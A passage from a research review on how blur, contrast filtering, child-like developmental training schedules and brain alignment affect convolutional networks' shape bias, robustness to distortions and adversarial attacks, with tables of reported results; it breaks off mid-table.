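The researchers also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the positions in a feature map that most support the chosen class. For digits and clothing, a larger share of the highlighted area belonged to the object in top-down networks than in ordinary ones. For clothing, the highlighted area also missed slightly more of the object. Part of the improvement in precision comes from the design, because an ordinary network's last feature maps are small and produce blurry highlights.

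In larger photographs, a top-down ResNet18 relied on details such as the spots on a dog and the cross on a church. These are only examples, and Lelekas and colleagues didn't measure shape bias. But the examples suggest that a network can process coarse information first and still base its decision on fine detail.

### Blurred pictures first

Changing the order across training is easier because it requires only a different sequence of pictures. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) trained MobileNet, a 28-layer convolutional network, on ImageNet. They made four blurred versions of the pictures, with cutoffs equivalent to 6, 18, 30 and 48 cycles per image, which follow the frequencies to which infants are most sensitive between birth and eight months. Infants can also see somewhat finer detail, so the filtered pictures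 are probably blurrier than an infant's view.

The researchers compared three training regimes:

- **Sharp only:** every picture was sharp throughout.
- **Gradual:** the network trained on each blur level in turn, starting with the strongest, and then on sharp pictures alone.
- **Mixed:** the levels came in the same order, but each new level supplied only half of the pictures and the earlier levels supplied the rest. In the final stage, half the pictures were sharp and an eighth came from each blur level.

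The table shows how often two of the networks chose the right label out of 1,000.

| Frequencies left in the test pictures | Sharp-only training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 cycles per image | 0% | 32% |
| Up to 18 | 21% | 48% |
| Up to 30 | 36% | 50% |
| Up to 48 | 48% | 51% |
| All | 60% | 51% |

The gradually trained network learned to recognise the most blurred pictures during the first stage, but its accuracy on them fell to 0% as soon as sharper pictures replaced them. It similarly lost some accuracy on the second blur level, but not on the two finer levels.

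Mixed training lowered accuracy on sharp pictures from 60% to 51%. Avberšek and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a trade-off between coarse and fine information. But the mixed network was also trained on far fewer sharp pictures. Each regime used about 9.6 million training pictures, counting repeats, and at most about a million of those in the mixed regime were sharp.

Twenty-eight people did a simpler version of the task online. They studied sharp examples from ten categories, such as hammerhead sharks and sports cars, and then classified pictures shown for 150 milliseconds. On the most blurred pictures, they were right almost three times as often as the sharp-only network, and the mixed network did about 10% better than people. Gradual training was no better than sharp-only training. When the pictures kept frequencies up to 18 cycles per image, people did almost as well as with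 sharp pictures, while the sharp-only network did much worse. People got no practice with blurred pictures in the experiment, but they had seen blurred objects all their lives, at the edge of their vision or out of focus.

Avberšek and colleagues also tested the networks on 18 hybrid images, nine with the same coarse content and nine with the same fine content. They measured how similar each network's activity was for each pair of images. In the last layer, the sharp-only network distinguished images that differed in fine content, but not those that differed only in coarse content. The mixed network distinguished both. After gradual training, a middle layer still responded to differences in coarse content, but the last layer didn't do so reliably. Some effect of the early blur may therefore have survived in the network without helping it recognise blurred objects.

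The training regimes made no clear difference to how the networks represented ordinary, unfiltered pictures. On one of two picture sets designed to separate an object's appearance from its category, all three networks grouped objects more by shape than by category. On the other, the sharp-only network slightly favoured the distinction between animate and inanimate objects over appearance, and this preference disappeared with mixed training. But the estimates were too uncertain to show a real change, so a modest effect remains possible.

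These results show that continued exposure to coarse pictures mattered, and that starting with them was not enough. They don't show whether the order helped, because mixed training also began with the most blurred pictures. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) mixed the pictures without any order, blurring a random half of them throughout training, and their AlexNet became about as resistant to blur as people are. A network that progressed from blurred to sharp pictures hardly improved on one trained only on sharp pictures, even when they varied the learning rate and the length of training.

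### Why the early learning disappears

A sharp picture contains all the coarse information in its blurred version, but a network can keep a coarse feature and still lose the ability to recognize blurred pictures. Suppose coarse evidence for a cat adds 2 to a score, and the network labels a picture "cat" whenever the score is above 1. Once fine evidence adds another 5, training might raise the threshold to 4 to exclude foxes with a similar outline. A blurred cat still scores 2, which is now too low. Avberšek and colleagues suggest that the network may even suppress the coarse information once finer information makes it redundant.

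Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence*, found that early learning from blurred images lasted for faces but not for objects. They trained separate AlexNets on objects and on the faces of 395 celebrities, in five stages that went from strong blur to none. The object network's accuracy on the most blurred images fell from 19.2% after the first stage to 0.37% after the second, where chance was 0.1%. The face network remained robust to blur until the end of training. It could recognise sharp faces after the first two stages, even though both used blurred pictures.

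The researchers' explanation is that the face network was almost perfect on its training pictures by the second stage, so later pictures caused little change in its weights. The object network kept making mistakes, and the new detail in each sharper stage could reduce them.

Several control experiments support this explanation over simpler ones. The object network still lost its robustness when Jang and Tong matched the object pictures to the faces in average strength at each frequency. Networks trained only on dog breeds or only on birds also did not become robust to strong blur, so the benefit for faces doesn't come from making fine distinctions in general. A network trained only to separate animate from inanimate objects lost its robustness too.

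Jang and Tong also showed each network striped patterns and recorded which frequency each unit responded to most strongly. In the object network, preferences moved towards higher frequencies in all five convolutional layers during training. At the end, its first two layers still preferred somewhat lower frequencies than those of a network trained only on sharp pictures, but the difference was small or absent in the later layers. The two networks were about equally accurate on blurred objects, so the lasting shift in the early filters had almost no effect on this ability.

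Later methods have kept some blurred pictures in training to prevent the loss. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), Raj and Gandhi blurred all the pictures at first, then brought in sharper ones while continuing to use the earlier blur levels. If $n_j$ is the number of epochs assigned to level $j$, a picture in stage $k$ has level $j$ with probability

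$$p_j = \frac{n_j}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i}$$

For CIFAR-10, the schedule assigned 13 epochs to strong blur, 27 to weaker blur and 160 to sharp pictures. The last stage mixed all three kinds of picture in the same proportions, so 6.5% had strong blur, 13.5% had weaker blur and 80% were sharp. Average error on distorted pictures fell by up to 8.3% on CIFAR-10 and 4.4% on a 100-class part of ImageNet. These distortions did not include the type of blur used in training.

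Raj and Gandhi present this as a partial answer to Achille and colleagues, who argued that blur early in training permanently reduces a network's accuracy. They accept that accuracy on ordinary pictures falls slightly, but consider the improved robustness worth the loss. They also argue that the initial period without fine detail is essential. The improvement over ordinary training can't establish that, because a fifth of the pictures remained blurred to the end. *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning* contrasts its results with Avberšek's finding that the benefits depended on continued blur, so researchers don't fully agree about this.

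Training on coarse pictures first can even make a network worse with blur. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FastDINOv2*, trained a vision transformer on pictures of half the usual width and height for 75% of the epochs, then on full-size ones. This reduced training time from 24 hours to 13.9 with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. The effect on distorted pictures was mixed:

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Small pictures first |
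|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6% | 78.4% |
| Altered contrast | 51.5% | 55.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 44.4% | 41.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 29.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network came to depend more on high frequencies, because it coped better with changes to coarse content and worse with damage to fine detail. The differences are small, and the result may not carry over to convolutional networks. Shrinking an image also differs from blurring it, because objects become smaller relative to the transformer's patches. Still, the result does not support the idea that training from coarse to fine produces a lasting preference for coarse information.

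### Blur throughout training

Constant exposure to blur has produced much larger changes. In *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, Jang and Tong (2024) trained eight convolutional networks in three ways. The first used only sharp pictures. The second used weak blur, based on measurements of how out of focus objects are just before people look at them. About 69% of these pictures were sharp, and most of the rest were slightly blurred. The third used strong blur, with equal shares of sharp pictures and four blur levels. The strongest level weakened frequencies above 6 cycles per image by more than half.

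In each layer, units preferred the highest frequencies after sharp-only training, intermediate ones after weak blur and the lowest after strong blur. Blur also widened the range of frequencies each unit responded to in most networks, especially in the middle layers. Because these ranges describe single units, they can't be compared directly with the bands that critical-band masking measures for a whole network. Here too, though, shape bias increased without narrower frequency tuning.

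In Jang and Tong's study, strong blur raised average shape bias above 60%, while weak blur raised it only slightly. Yoshihara and colleagues also found only a small increase, and almost none with 1,000 classes. Their network trained on half blurred and half sharp pictures had a lower shape bias than one trained only on blurred pictures. Jang and Tong's strongest regime blurred four-fifths of the pictures, some twice as heavily as Yoshihara and colleagues did, so the amount of blur may explain part of the disagreement between the studies.

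The higher shape bias of networks trained with blur may come from local features, as it may for networks trained on stylized images. Jang and Tong mapped the image areas that most influenced a VGG-19 trained with strong blur, and in their two examples these were distinctive parts, a bottle's cap and a dog's head. Yoshihara and colleagues tested sensitivity to global arrangement more directly by covering alternate squares of a picture in grey. People lose little accuracy on such pictures because the overall layout remains visible, but networks lose much more, and training with blur didn't reduce the loss.

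Jang and Tong's networks trained with strong blur were also more robust to several kinds of noise and image compression, but not to fog, snow or reduced contrast. Adversarial perturbations still fooled them easily. In one adversarial test, accuracy was 12.0% after training with strong blur, compared with 4.5% after training on sharp images only.

Training with blur also brought the networks' activity closer to recordings from brains. Jang and Tong used brain scans of ten people who had viewed sharp, low-pass and high-pass pictures of objects. They calculated which pictures produced similar activity in each brain area and each network layer, then measured how well the brain and network results agreed. With all the pictures combined, both kinds of blur training improved the match in early visual areas and in areas that respond to objects.

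Early visual areas responded similarly to different high-pass pictures, whereas standard networks distinguished them easily. Networks trained with blur distinguished them less well, which made them more like the brain areas and accounted for part of the improvement.

In recordings from macaques, strong blur improved predictions for the first two visual areas but not for V4 or the inferior temporal cortex, which are more closely involved in recognising objects. The monkeys had viewed only sharp pictures, so the improvement wasn't limited to blurred input. By contrast, Avberšek found no clear change on unfiltered pictures, but mainly compared networks with judgements about objects rather than with early visual areas. Jang and Tong also tested a network with recurrent connections, which could in principle use coarse information before fine within one presentation. It gained no more from blur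 than a feedforward network of similar depth.

To find where the resistance to blur arises, Yoshihara and colleagues compared each layer's activity for sharp and blurred versions of the same picture. In the first layer, the correlation was 0.76 after sharp-only training and 0.84 after mixed training. Through the later convolutional layers, it fell after sharp-only training but stayed high after mixed training. They then replaced the first layer with filters that were modelled on the visual cortex and stayed fixed during training. Mixed training still made the later layers respond more similarly to the two versions, and the network was about as resistant to blur as before, so the change in the first layer was helpful but unnecessary.

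The network's ability to recognise blurred pictures depended heavily on having blurred training examples of each category, so it had not learned a general way to recognise objects from their coarse form. When one of 16 categories had no blurred examples in training, the network recognised only 19% of that category's blurred pictures, compared with 78% for the other categories. When eight categories had none, it recognised 5% of the blurred pictures in those eight, about the level of guessing.

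### Penalising fine detail and widening the pooling

Another approach is to discourage early filters from responding to fine detail. Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, added a penalty to the first three convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. If $x$ is a layer's input, $x'$ a blurred copy and $w$ a filter, the training objective for one such layer is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\text{mean}\big[(w * x - w * x')^2\big]$$

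Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong labels, $*$ means convolution, and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, weights the new term. The difference inside the brackets equals $w*(x-x')$, the filter's response to the detail that blurring removed.

On CIFAR-10, average accuracy on distorted pictures rose only from 68.3% to 68.6%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84.8% to 84.2%. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 70.9% to 72.8%, but accuracy on noisy ones fell from 51.5% to 49.6%, almost entirely because of one type of noise. The penalty may have had little effect because ResNet-18 normally rescales each filter's output, so training can reduce the penalty by shrinking all of a filter's weights without changing which frequencies it prefers. Ranabhat and colleagues left measuring shape bias to future work, so the experiment doesn't show that the method promotes it.

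Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, tried to make a trained network use a wider area without changing its filters. With a dilation of 2, max-pooling skips every other position, so a 3×3 window still takes the highest of nine values but draws them from a 5×5 area. They made this change in a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, and retrained only its last layer. They also tested a version whose filters had been similarly dilated before training on ImageNet.

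| Test pictures | Standard | Wider pooling | Wider filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 54.5% | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Silhouettes | 92.9% | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Anime faces | 70.8% | 69.2% | 75.1% |
| Traffic signs | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| Textures | 46.6% | 42.9% | 46.8% |
| Dog breeds | 71.5% | 58.7% | 45.0% |

Sawada and colleagues think wider pooling shifts networks towards shape and makes them less accurate on pictures rich in texture. They recommend the method for datasets whose pictures change little when a program smooths their surfaces. The first four datasets in the table meet their threshold for this, but accuracy fell on two of them.

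The change also adds only four pixels to the receptive fields of later units, which already span hundreds, because ResNeXt-50 has a single max-pooling layer, after one filter layer with a stride of 2. A simpler explanation for the large drop in performance on dog breeds is that the frozen filters received feature maps unlike those they had been trained on. The wider filters, which were trained on the feature maps they received, improved results on all four shape-rich datasets but did even worse on dog breeds. Sawada and colleagues didn't test either network on images with conflicting shape and texture, so their results show which pictures each network does well on, but not which of the two cues it relies on more.

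## Training that imitates the development of a child's vision

Babies at first see little colour or fine detail, and they miss faint differences between light and dark. According to the adaptive initial degradation hypothesis, these limits help children learn to see. A baby who can't make out detail has to recognise things by their broad layout, and may continue to do so after the detail becomes visible. In most experiments, networks trained first on blurred images did not keep relying on broad layout once the images were sharp. Some researchers have therefore imitated more of a child's visual development at once.

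### Children treated for cataracts

Much of the human evidence comes from children born with dense cataracts, which cloud the lenses of both eyes. These children start to see later than usual, after surgeons remove the cataracts, and may skip part of the blurry, nearly colourless stage. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* that the children can later tell faces apart by their individual features but miss changes in how the features are arranged. They also recognise grey pictures much less well than colour ones.

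Both difficulties fit the hypothesis, because a child who skipped the early stage never had to manage without detail or colour. Lu and colleagues likewise think children have lasting trouble with arrangement because they missed part of the normal progression.

But the children also spent weeks or months with almost no useful vision, which could have caused the damage by itself. The review *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* explains that animal experiments in the 1960s showed the visual cortex needs early input to develop properly. Each additional week of deprivation in the first three or four months of life causes a lasting loss of acuity, according to *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients*. People treated after the age of five months also have lasting problems with more complex visual tasks, while those whose cataracts developed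 later in childhood do much better.

So a child may struggle to perceive how the features of a face are arranged because of the months without sight, whether or not the missing blur mattered. Networks can help separate these two possible causes because a researcher can leave out the blurry stage without also adding a period with no visual input.

### From a child's age to a filtered picture

Lu and colleagues call their training method a developmental visual diet. They collected measurements of people's vision from birth to age 25 and fitted smooth curves to them. During training, a program looks up the network's simulated age, $t$ months, and alters each picture in three ways.

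The first alteration is blur, to imitate poor acuity. Eye tests express acuity as a fraction such as 20/600, which means that a person has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 600. For a picture $w$ pixels wide and an acuity of $x$, the blur has a spread of

$$\sigma = \frac{4 \times (20/600) \times w}{100\,x}$$

In a picture 224 pixels wide, the blur has a spread of 9 pixels for an acuity of 20/600, 1.5 pixels for 20/100 and 0.3 pixels for 20/20. A spread of 9 pixels reduces a wave at 15 cycles per image to less than 0.1% of its original strength.

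The second alteration imitates low contrast sensitivity, which makes faint patterns invisible. The program splits the picture into waves and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold:

$$T_t = \frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(\lfloor t/\lambda \rfloor,\,1)}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave in the picture, and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers choose $\beta$, which sets the threshold at birth, and $\lambda$, which makes the threshold fall faster as the child grows. In one of their main versions, $\beta$ is 0.0001, so when $C_t$ is 0, every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power is deleted.

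Blur removes waves based on their frequency, and the contrast filter based on their strength. The table shows the difference for four invented waves, with a contrast threshold of 100.

| Wave | Power | After strong blur | After the contrast filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse and strong | 1,000,000 | Kept | Kept |
| Coarse and weak | 50 | Kept | Removed |
| Fine and strong | 200 | Removed | Kept |
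| Fine and weak | 5 | Removed | Removed |

Finally, the program mixes the colour picture with a grey copy. If $S_t$ is the child's colour sensitivity as a share of an adult's, the result is

$$I_t = (1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}} + S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets how many months the simulated child ages in each epoch. At two months per epoch, the simulated child turns 25 after 150 epochs. The researchers tested every network on sharp, full-colour pictures, whatever its simulated age.

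### Shape bias after child-like training

The main experiments used ResNet-50 and ran for 300 epochs. Lu and colleagues first tried 48 combinations of settings on a small collection of 280,000 pictures and found that higher shape bias tended to come with lower accuracy. They picked one version that favours accuracy (DVD-P), one that favours shape (DVD-S) and a balanced one (DVD-B), then trained all three on the full ecoset collection, which has 1.5 million pictures in 565 categories.

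| Training on ecoset | Months per epoch | Epochs to reach age 25 | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | – | – | 34% |
| DVD-P | 4 | 75 | 70% |
| DVD-B | 2 | 150 | 83% |
| DVD-S | 1 | 300 | 90% |

On the same images, children aged four to six average about 88% and adults about 96%. DVD-P was also slightly more accurate than the standard network on ordinary pictures (65.0% against 63.0%), so shape bias can rise substantially without lowering accuracy. The balanced version lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy.

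The effect also appeared with ImageNet, with eight other network designs, including transformers, and with two training methods that don't use labels. That is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one network or one set of pictures. The exact scores are less certain. Most come from a single training run, and the researchers usually plot the spread across the test's 16 categories, which doesn't show how much a second run would differ. Their shape bias is the median of the category scores, so a few categories in which the network favors texture have little influence on it. The researchers also chose the three versions partly by their scores on the conflict images, so those scores may be a little too high.

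The conflict test's images have texture in the background, which is a known flaw of the test. Maps of influential areas showed that the standard ResNet-50 used small patches and scattered bits of background, while DVD-B mostly used patches spread over the object. Part of the rise in shape bias may therefore come from ignoring the background.

DVD-B already had a strong shape bias after about ten epochs, a simulated age of 20 months. Lu and colleagues compare this with children, who show a shape bias by around age two. The comparison is loose, because the evidence they cite for children concerns how toddlers learn nouns. The match in age also depends on counting each epoch as two months.

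### Shapes hidden in scenes

Lu and colleagues also used IllusionBench, a test without style transfer. It has 6,874 pictures of scenes, such as a forest, a market or sand dunes, whose contents are arranged to form one of 16 shapes, such as a teapot or a guitar. People find the shapes easily. The researchers sorted ImageNet's 1,000 labels into shape groups and scene groups, then counted how often each model's answer belonged to the right shape group.

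| Model | Named the hidden shape |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 8.71% |
| ResNet-50, stylized images | 14.32% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 15.17% |
| DVD-P | 16.43% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 16.72% |
| ViT-L, a large transformer | 17.13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.24% |
| DVD-S | 36.21% |

The fourfold rise from the standard network to DVD-S is the best sign that this training changes more than a network's preference for shape. Training on stylized images also produces a high shape bias, but the resulting network did far worse than DVD-S on hidden shapes. When the researchers mapped which pictures the networks represented as similar, the network trained on stylized images grouped them by scene, while the child-like networks grouped them by shape.

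The improvement depends a lot on the version, though. DVD-P had a shape bias of 70% on ecoset, but in this test the ImageNet version did no better than CLIP's ResNet-50. DVD-S named the scene in only 20% of pictures, compared with about 60% for other models, but about 44% of its answers matched neither the shape nor the scene.

The comparison with the language models is unfair. Lu and colleagues write that they prompted these models to spot the shape, but the prompt they report asks only for the picture's ImageNet class. If the picture shows a forest shaped like a guitar, naming something in the forest is a reasonable answer to that prompt. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the table.

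It's also unclear whether DVD-S finds hidden shapes by relating distant parts. If broad areas of light and dark carry the shape, a network that has learned to disregard faint patterns would have an advantage without combining separate details. Visual anagrams would be a stricter test, because they depict different animals with the same pieces.

### Contrast matters more than blur

Lu and colleagues trained networks with every combination of the three alterations, using the DVD-B settings, to find out which part of the diet produced the shape bias.

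| Alterations during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Acuity | 41% |
| Acuity and colour | 44% |
| Contrast sensitivity | 73% |
| All three | 85% |

The full diet raised shape bias by 51 points, while contrast sensitivity alone raised it by 39 and acuity alone by 7. This is surprising because earlier studies of child-like training had concentrated on blur, though each combination was run only once. If blur on a child's schedule adds only a few points, that would explain why earlier networks trained from blurred to sharp pictures ended up much like ordinary ones.

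A likely reason the contrast filter works better than blur is that it leaves the network less surface pattern to learn from but keeps many of the contours. A long, straight edge concentrates its power in relatively few waves, all running in the same direction, while random speckle spreads its power thinly over waves in every direction. A threshold on power therefore tends to keep the edge and delete the speckle, whereas blur weakens the fine part of both. This is probably only part of the explanation, since regular stripes are also strong and would survive the filter.

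However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of contrast and coarseness. The weak waves in a photograph are mostly fine, so the network trained with only the contrast filter also received less fine detail than usual.

The contrast filter also affected the pictures for longer than the blur did, because contrast sensitivity matures more slowly than acuity. Lu and colleagues suggest that this longer immaturity may itself strengthen the effect. Blur alone had a much larger effect in Jang and Tong's networks, which saw strong blur throughout training. The separate-factor test is therefore good evidence against a child's brief period of blur as the main cause of shape bias, but weaker evidence against blur in general. A fairer comparison would give both filters the same schedule and have them remove the same share of each picture's fine detail.

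Children's object recognition also suggests that shape is more than coarse information. In Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective*, children recognised silhouettes of eight familiar kinds of object about as well as realistic pictures, and better than blurred ones. A silhouette has no surface detail, but its outline is sharp. If children relied only on low frequencies, blurring the pictures should have had little effect on recognition.

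### Whether the order matters

Training a network on images of varying quality could change its bias towards shape or texture, whatever order the images come in. To test this, Lu and colleagues trained a version of DVD-B in which the levels of acuity, contrast and colour came in random order. The network trained in chronological order had a markedly higher shape bias than the random-order version from a simulated age of 20 months onwards. It classified more images by shape and fewer by texture, so the difference wasn't just a matter of general accuracy. Each result is an average of three runs, which makes this one of the better-supported findings in the study.

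The researchers show the gap between chronological and shuffled training only as curves, so they give no exact figure for how much of the rise in shape bias comes from order. The experiment also cannot show that the early stages have to come first, because chronological training ends with the clearest pictures, which most resemble the test pictures, while shuffled training can end with pictures of any clarity.

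Cai and colleagues tested order more thoroughly, though they mostly measured its effect on robustness. They trained networks on unlabelled videos of objects to produce similar outputs for neighbouring frames and for altered copies of the same frame. In the combined version, CATDiet, the pictures went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp over 30 epochs. They then trained a simple classifier on each network's outputs and measured its error on distorted pictures, on a scale where AlexNet's error is 100.

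With the colour schedule alone, the error was 84.4 in the natural order, 87.3 in shuffled order and 95.2 in reverse, compared with 90.8 for a network that saw full colour throughout. The natural order also gave better results than shuffled or reverse order for blur. The reversed colour schedule may have done poorly because the network finished its training on nearly grey pictures and then had to classify coloured ones.

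In a further experiment, Cai and colleagues dealt with this problem by ending every network's training in the same way. They used video from a camera that one child wore on the head between the ages of 6 and 32 months. After 30 epochs of CATDiet, in natural or shuffled order, the networks had 70 epochs of ordinary training. One ResNet then recognised 63.1% of objects in similar video after the natural order, 56.4% after the shuffled order and 55.1% after ordinary training alone. The effect of the order of the early training seems to have lasted through 70 epochs of sharp, coloured pictures, longer than the benefits of early blur lasted in Avberšek's experiment.

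The same experiment says much less about shape. The table gives the shape bias for each combination of network and label-free training method.

| Network | Natural order first | Shuffled order first | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, SimCLR | 20.7% | 13.8% | 20.7% |
| ResNet, SimCLR | 41.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Transformer, DINO | 23.3% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| ResNet, DINO | 25.9% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

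Cai and colleagues describe these as human-like shape biases, but every network classified the images mostly by texture. The test also used only three of the 16 categories, which leaves 30 conflict images. The percentages in the second row match 10 and 9 images out of 24. When the other percentages are converted to image counts in the same way, the advantage over ordinary training is a single image in each of three rows and zero in the fourth. The denominator of their score is also unusual. It includes an image if any of the three networks in the row matched either cue, so the score can't be compared directly with other shape-bias scores.

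In *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*, Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr used ecoset to study how well a network learns broad categories and then finer ones. They varied whether training began with blur, how quickly the blur disappeared, and whether the pictures were grey or coloured. If starting with blur made category learning faster or better, that would be a reason to do it even if the network ended up using texture as much as before.

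### What early limits might leave behind

Early pictures could have a lasting effect if a network is easier to change at the start of training. Cai and colleagues tracked how strongly small changes in the weights affected a network's output. During CATDiet training, this sensitivity rose until about the fifth epoch and then declined. When the training order was shuffled, it fell from the beginning. The peak came during the first stage, when the pictures were blurriest and greyest. The researchers compare the curve with the rise and fall of synapse density in the macaque visual cortex. This similarity only suggests a shared mechanism, because two curves can have the same shape for different reasons.

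In *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction*, Vogelsang and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that early limits on people's vision may help to create the separate magnocellular (coarse) and parvocellular (fine) pathways. Infants have poor acuity and poor colour vision at the same time. Cells that develop their tuning during this period could stay tuned to coarse, colourless patterns, while cells that develop it later could become tuned to detail and colour.

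A similar process in a network would have a lasting effect on its early filters. But the small shift that Jang and Tong found in those filters didn't help the network recognize blurred objects, so later layers would also have to keep using what the coarse filters detect.

All these experiments treat immature vision as a filter on the picture and leave out the immaturity of the brain. Mohapatra (2026), in *Simulating Infant Senses with Age-Tuned Networks*, placed filters for different ages in front of small networks that learned to predict their input over a simulated first year. At the newborn stage, the position of a toy could not be read from the network's activity ($R^2$ = 0.00, where 1 would be a perfect reading). A network trained directly for that task on the same filtered pictures reached 0.57, so the pictures evidently contained information that the first network had not yet learned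 to extract.

Babies may be in the same position. Lu's filters are based on measurements of what infants respond to, which depends on both the eye and the brain, but the filters remove everything infants don't respond to from the picture. If a baby's poor acuity comes partly from an immature cortex, the cortex learns from signals that are sharper than the filtered pictures.

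## What this implies for perceptual errors

If reliance on certain frequencies or on texture explains how networks classify images, it should also explain why they make errors that people mostly don't. Networks misclassify blurred and noisy images. They can also misclassify an object because of a misleading surface, or change their output after an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the image computed to cause an error. Reliance on fine detail and reliance on texture lead to different predictions about each kind of error.

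| Error | If networks rely on fine detail | If networks rely on texture |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or noisy picture | Blur and fine noise do the most harm, and coarse noise does little | Anything that hides the surface does harm, and a shape-biased network copes better |
| Misleading surface | Blurring away the surface pattern restores the right answer | The answer names the surface's class, even if the pattern is coarse |
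| Adversarial perturbation | Perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, and a network that uses coarse information resists them | Perturbations change the surface pattern, and a shape-biased network resists them |

Earlier results only partly fit these predictions. A preference for fine detail doesn't explain why fairly coarse noise also harms ResNet-50, and VGG-19's answers usually matched neither the shape nor the texture of Baker's textured silhouettes. But blurring conflict images shifted a large transformer's answers towards shape, as the frequency explanation predicts.

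### Brain-aligned networks and the frequencies they use

An adversarial attack starts from a picture $x$ that a network $f$ classifies correctly as $y$. It looks for the change $\tau$ that most increases the training penalty $L$ without altering any pixel by more than a limit $\epsilon$:

$$\tau = \underset{|\tau|\le\epsilon}{\text{argmax}}\; L\big(f(x+\tau),\,y\big)$$

A common method starts by adding faint random noise to an image. It then calculates whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the penalty, changes them all slightly, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. With a limit of 3/255, just over 1% of the range from black to white, people can barely see the changes.

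Shao and colleagues examined networks that resist such attacks better than usual. Each network had learned to classify pictures while also matching the activity that pictures evoke in one of seven visual areas of the human brain. Networks matched to later areas were more robust. Control networks that matched random signals, or the brain's responses to the wrong pictures, didn't show the same improvement.

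To find the frequencies each network relied on, the researchers attacked it and measured how the power of the successful perturbations was spread across frequencies. An attack has a limited budget, so it should concentrate on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. In four bands, a network's reliance was related to its robustness:

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness |
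|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (the human band from noise masking) | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | −0.81 |

These are rank correlations. If $d$ is the difference between a network's rank on one measure and its rank on the other, then for $n$ networks

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The comparison measured each of ten networks against an ordinary one. The ranking by reliance on the human band almost exactly matched the ranking by robustness, with $\rho = 0.98$. This is the correlation produced by swapping two pairs of neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking ($\sum d^2 = 4$).

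Reliance on the human band and robustness were both measured with the same kind of attack, so the results don't establish that the human band makes vision robust. Anything that makes a network harder to attack may also change which perturbations succeed, and so change its apparent reliance on the band.

### Steering a network towards a band

Shao and colleagues tested the causal claim without brain data, by changing the frequencies in the training pictures. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 50 ImageNet categories and replaced 30% or 50% of the pictures with partly scrambled ones. The scrambling kept the strength of every frequency but randomised the phases outside a chosen band, so only that band preserved the picture's structure. They trained five networks for each condition and attacked them at seven strengths.

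| Frequencies left intact in the altered pictures | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human band | Lower, and lower still with more altered pictures |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | About the same or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies and part of the human band | About the same or slightly higher |
| Human band in some pictures, below 3.5 in others | Lower |
| Everything except the human band | Lower |
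| Everything except below 3.5 | Lower by a larger amount |

The training did shift each network's reliance towards the intended frequency band, so the failure wasn't because the method had no effect. The networks trained towards low frequencies became slightly more robust, but they gained less than the brain-aligned networks had, even though their reliance shifted much more.

This experiment tests whether relying on the human band causes robustness, because it changes that reliance without changing everything else that brain alignment changes. If relying on the band made a network robust, networks that learned to use it by another route should also have become more robust, but they became less robust. A better explanation is that brain alignment both makes a network robust and shifts it towards the human band. Robustness and reliance on the band would then rise together across brain-aligned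 networks even if neither caused the other.

The frequency band a network relies on does not determine what the network extracts from it. Consistent with this, most of the steered networks were hardly more similar to the human brain than ordinary ones in how they grouped 1,000 pictures. Shao and colleagues suggest that robustness may depend on how well a network separates categories, with frequency preferences as a by-product.

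The experiment doesn't rule out every role for frequency. It influenced whole networks through their training images, whereas individual cells in the visual cortex respond best to different frequencies, and this tuning may be partly built in. A network with suitable fixed filters might behave differently.

### What adversarial training changes

The usual defence against attacks is adversarial training, which attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to give the right label anyway. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the goal is

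$$\min_\theta\; \text{mean}\Big[\max_{\Delta}\, L\big(f_\theta(x+\Delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner step finds the worst allowed perturbation $\Delta$ for each picture, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting penalty.

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) compared standard and adversarially trained versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. On conflict images, the average share of shape answers was 25% for the standard versions and 67% for the adversarially trained ones. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, and its last four rows include only images that both versions had classified correctly before the images were altered.

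| Test of ResNet-50 | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
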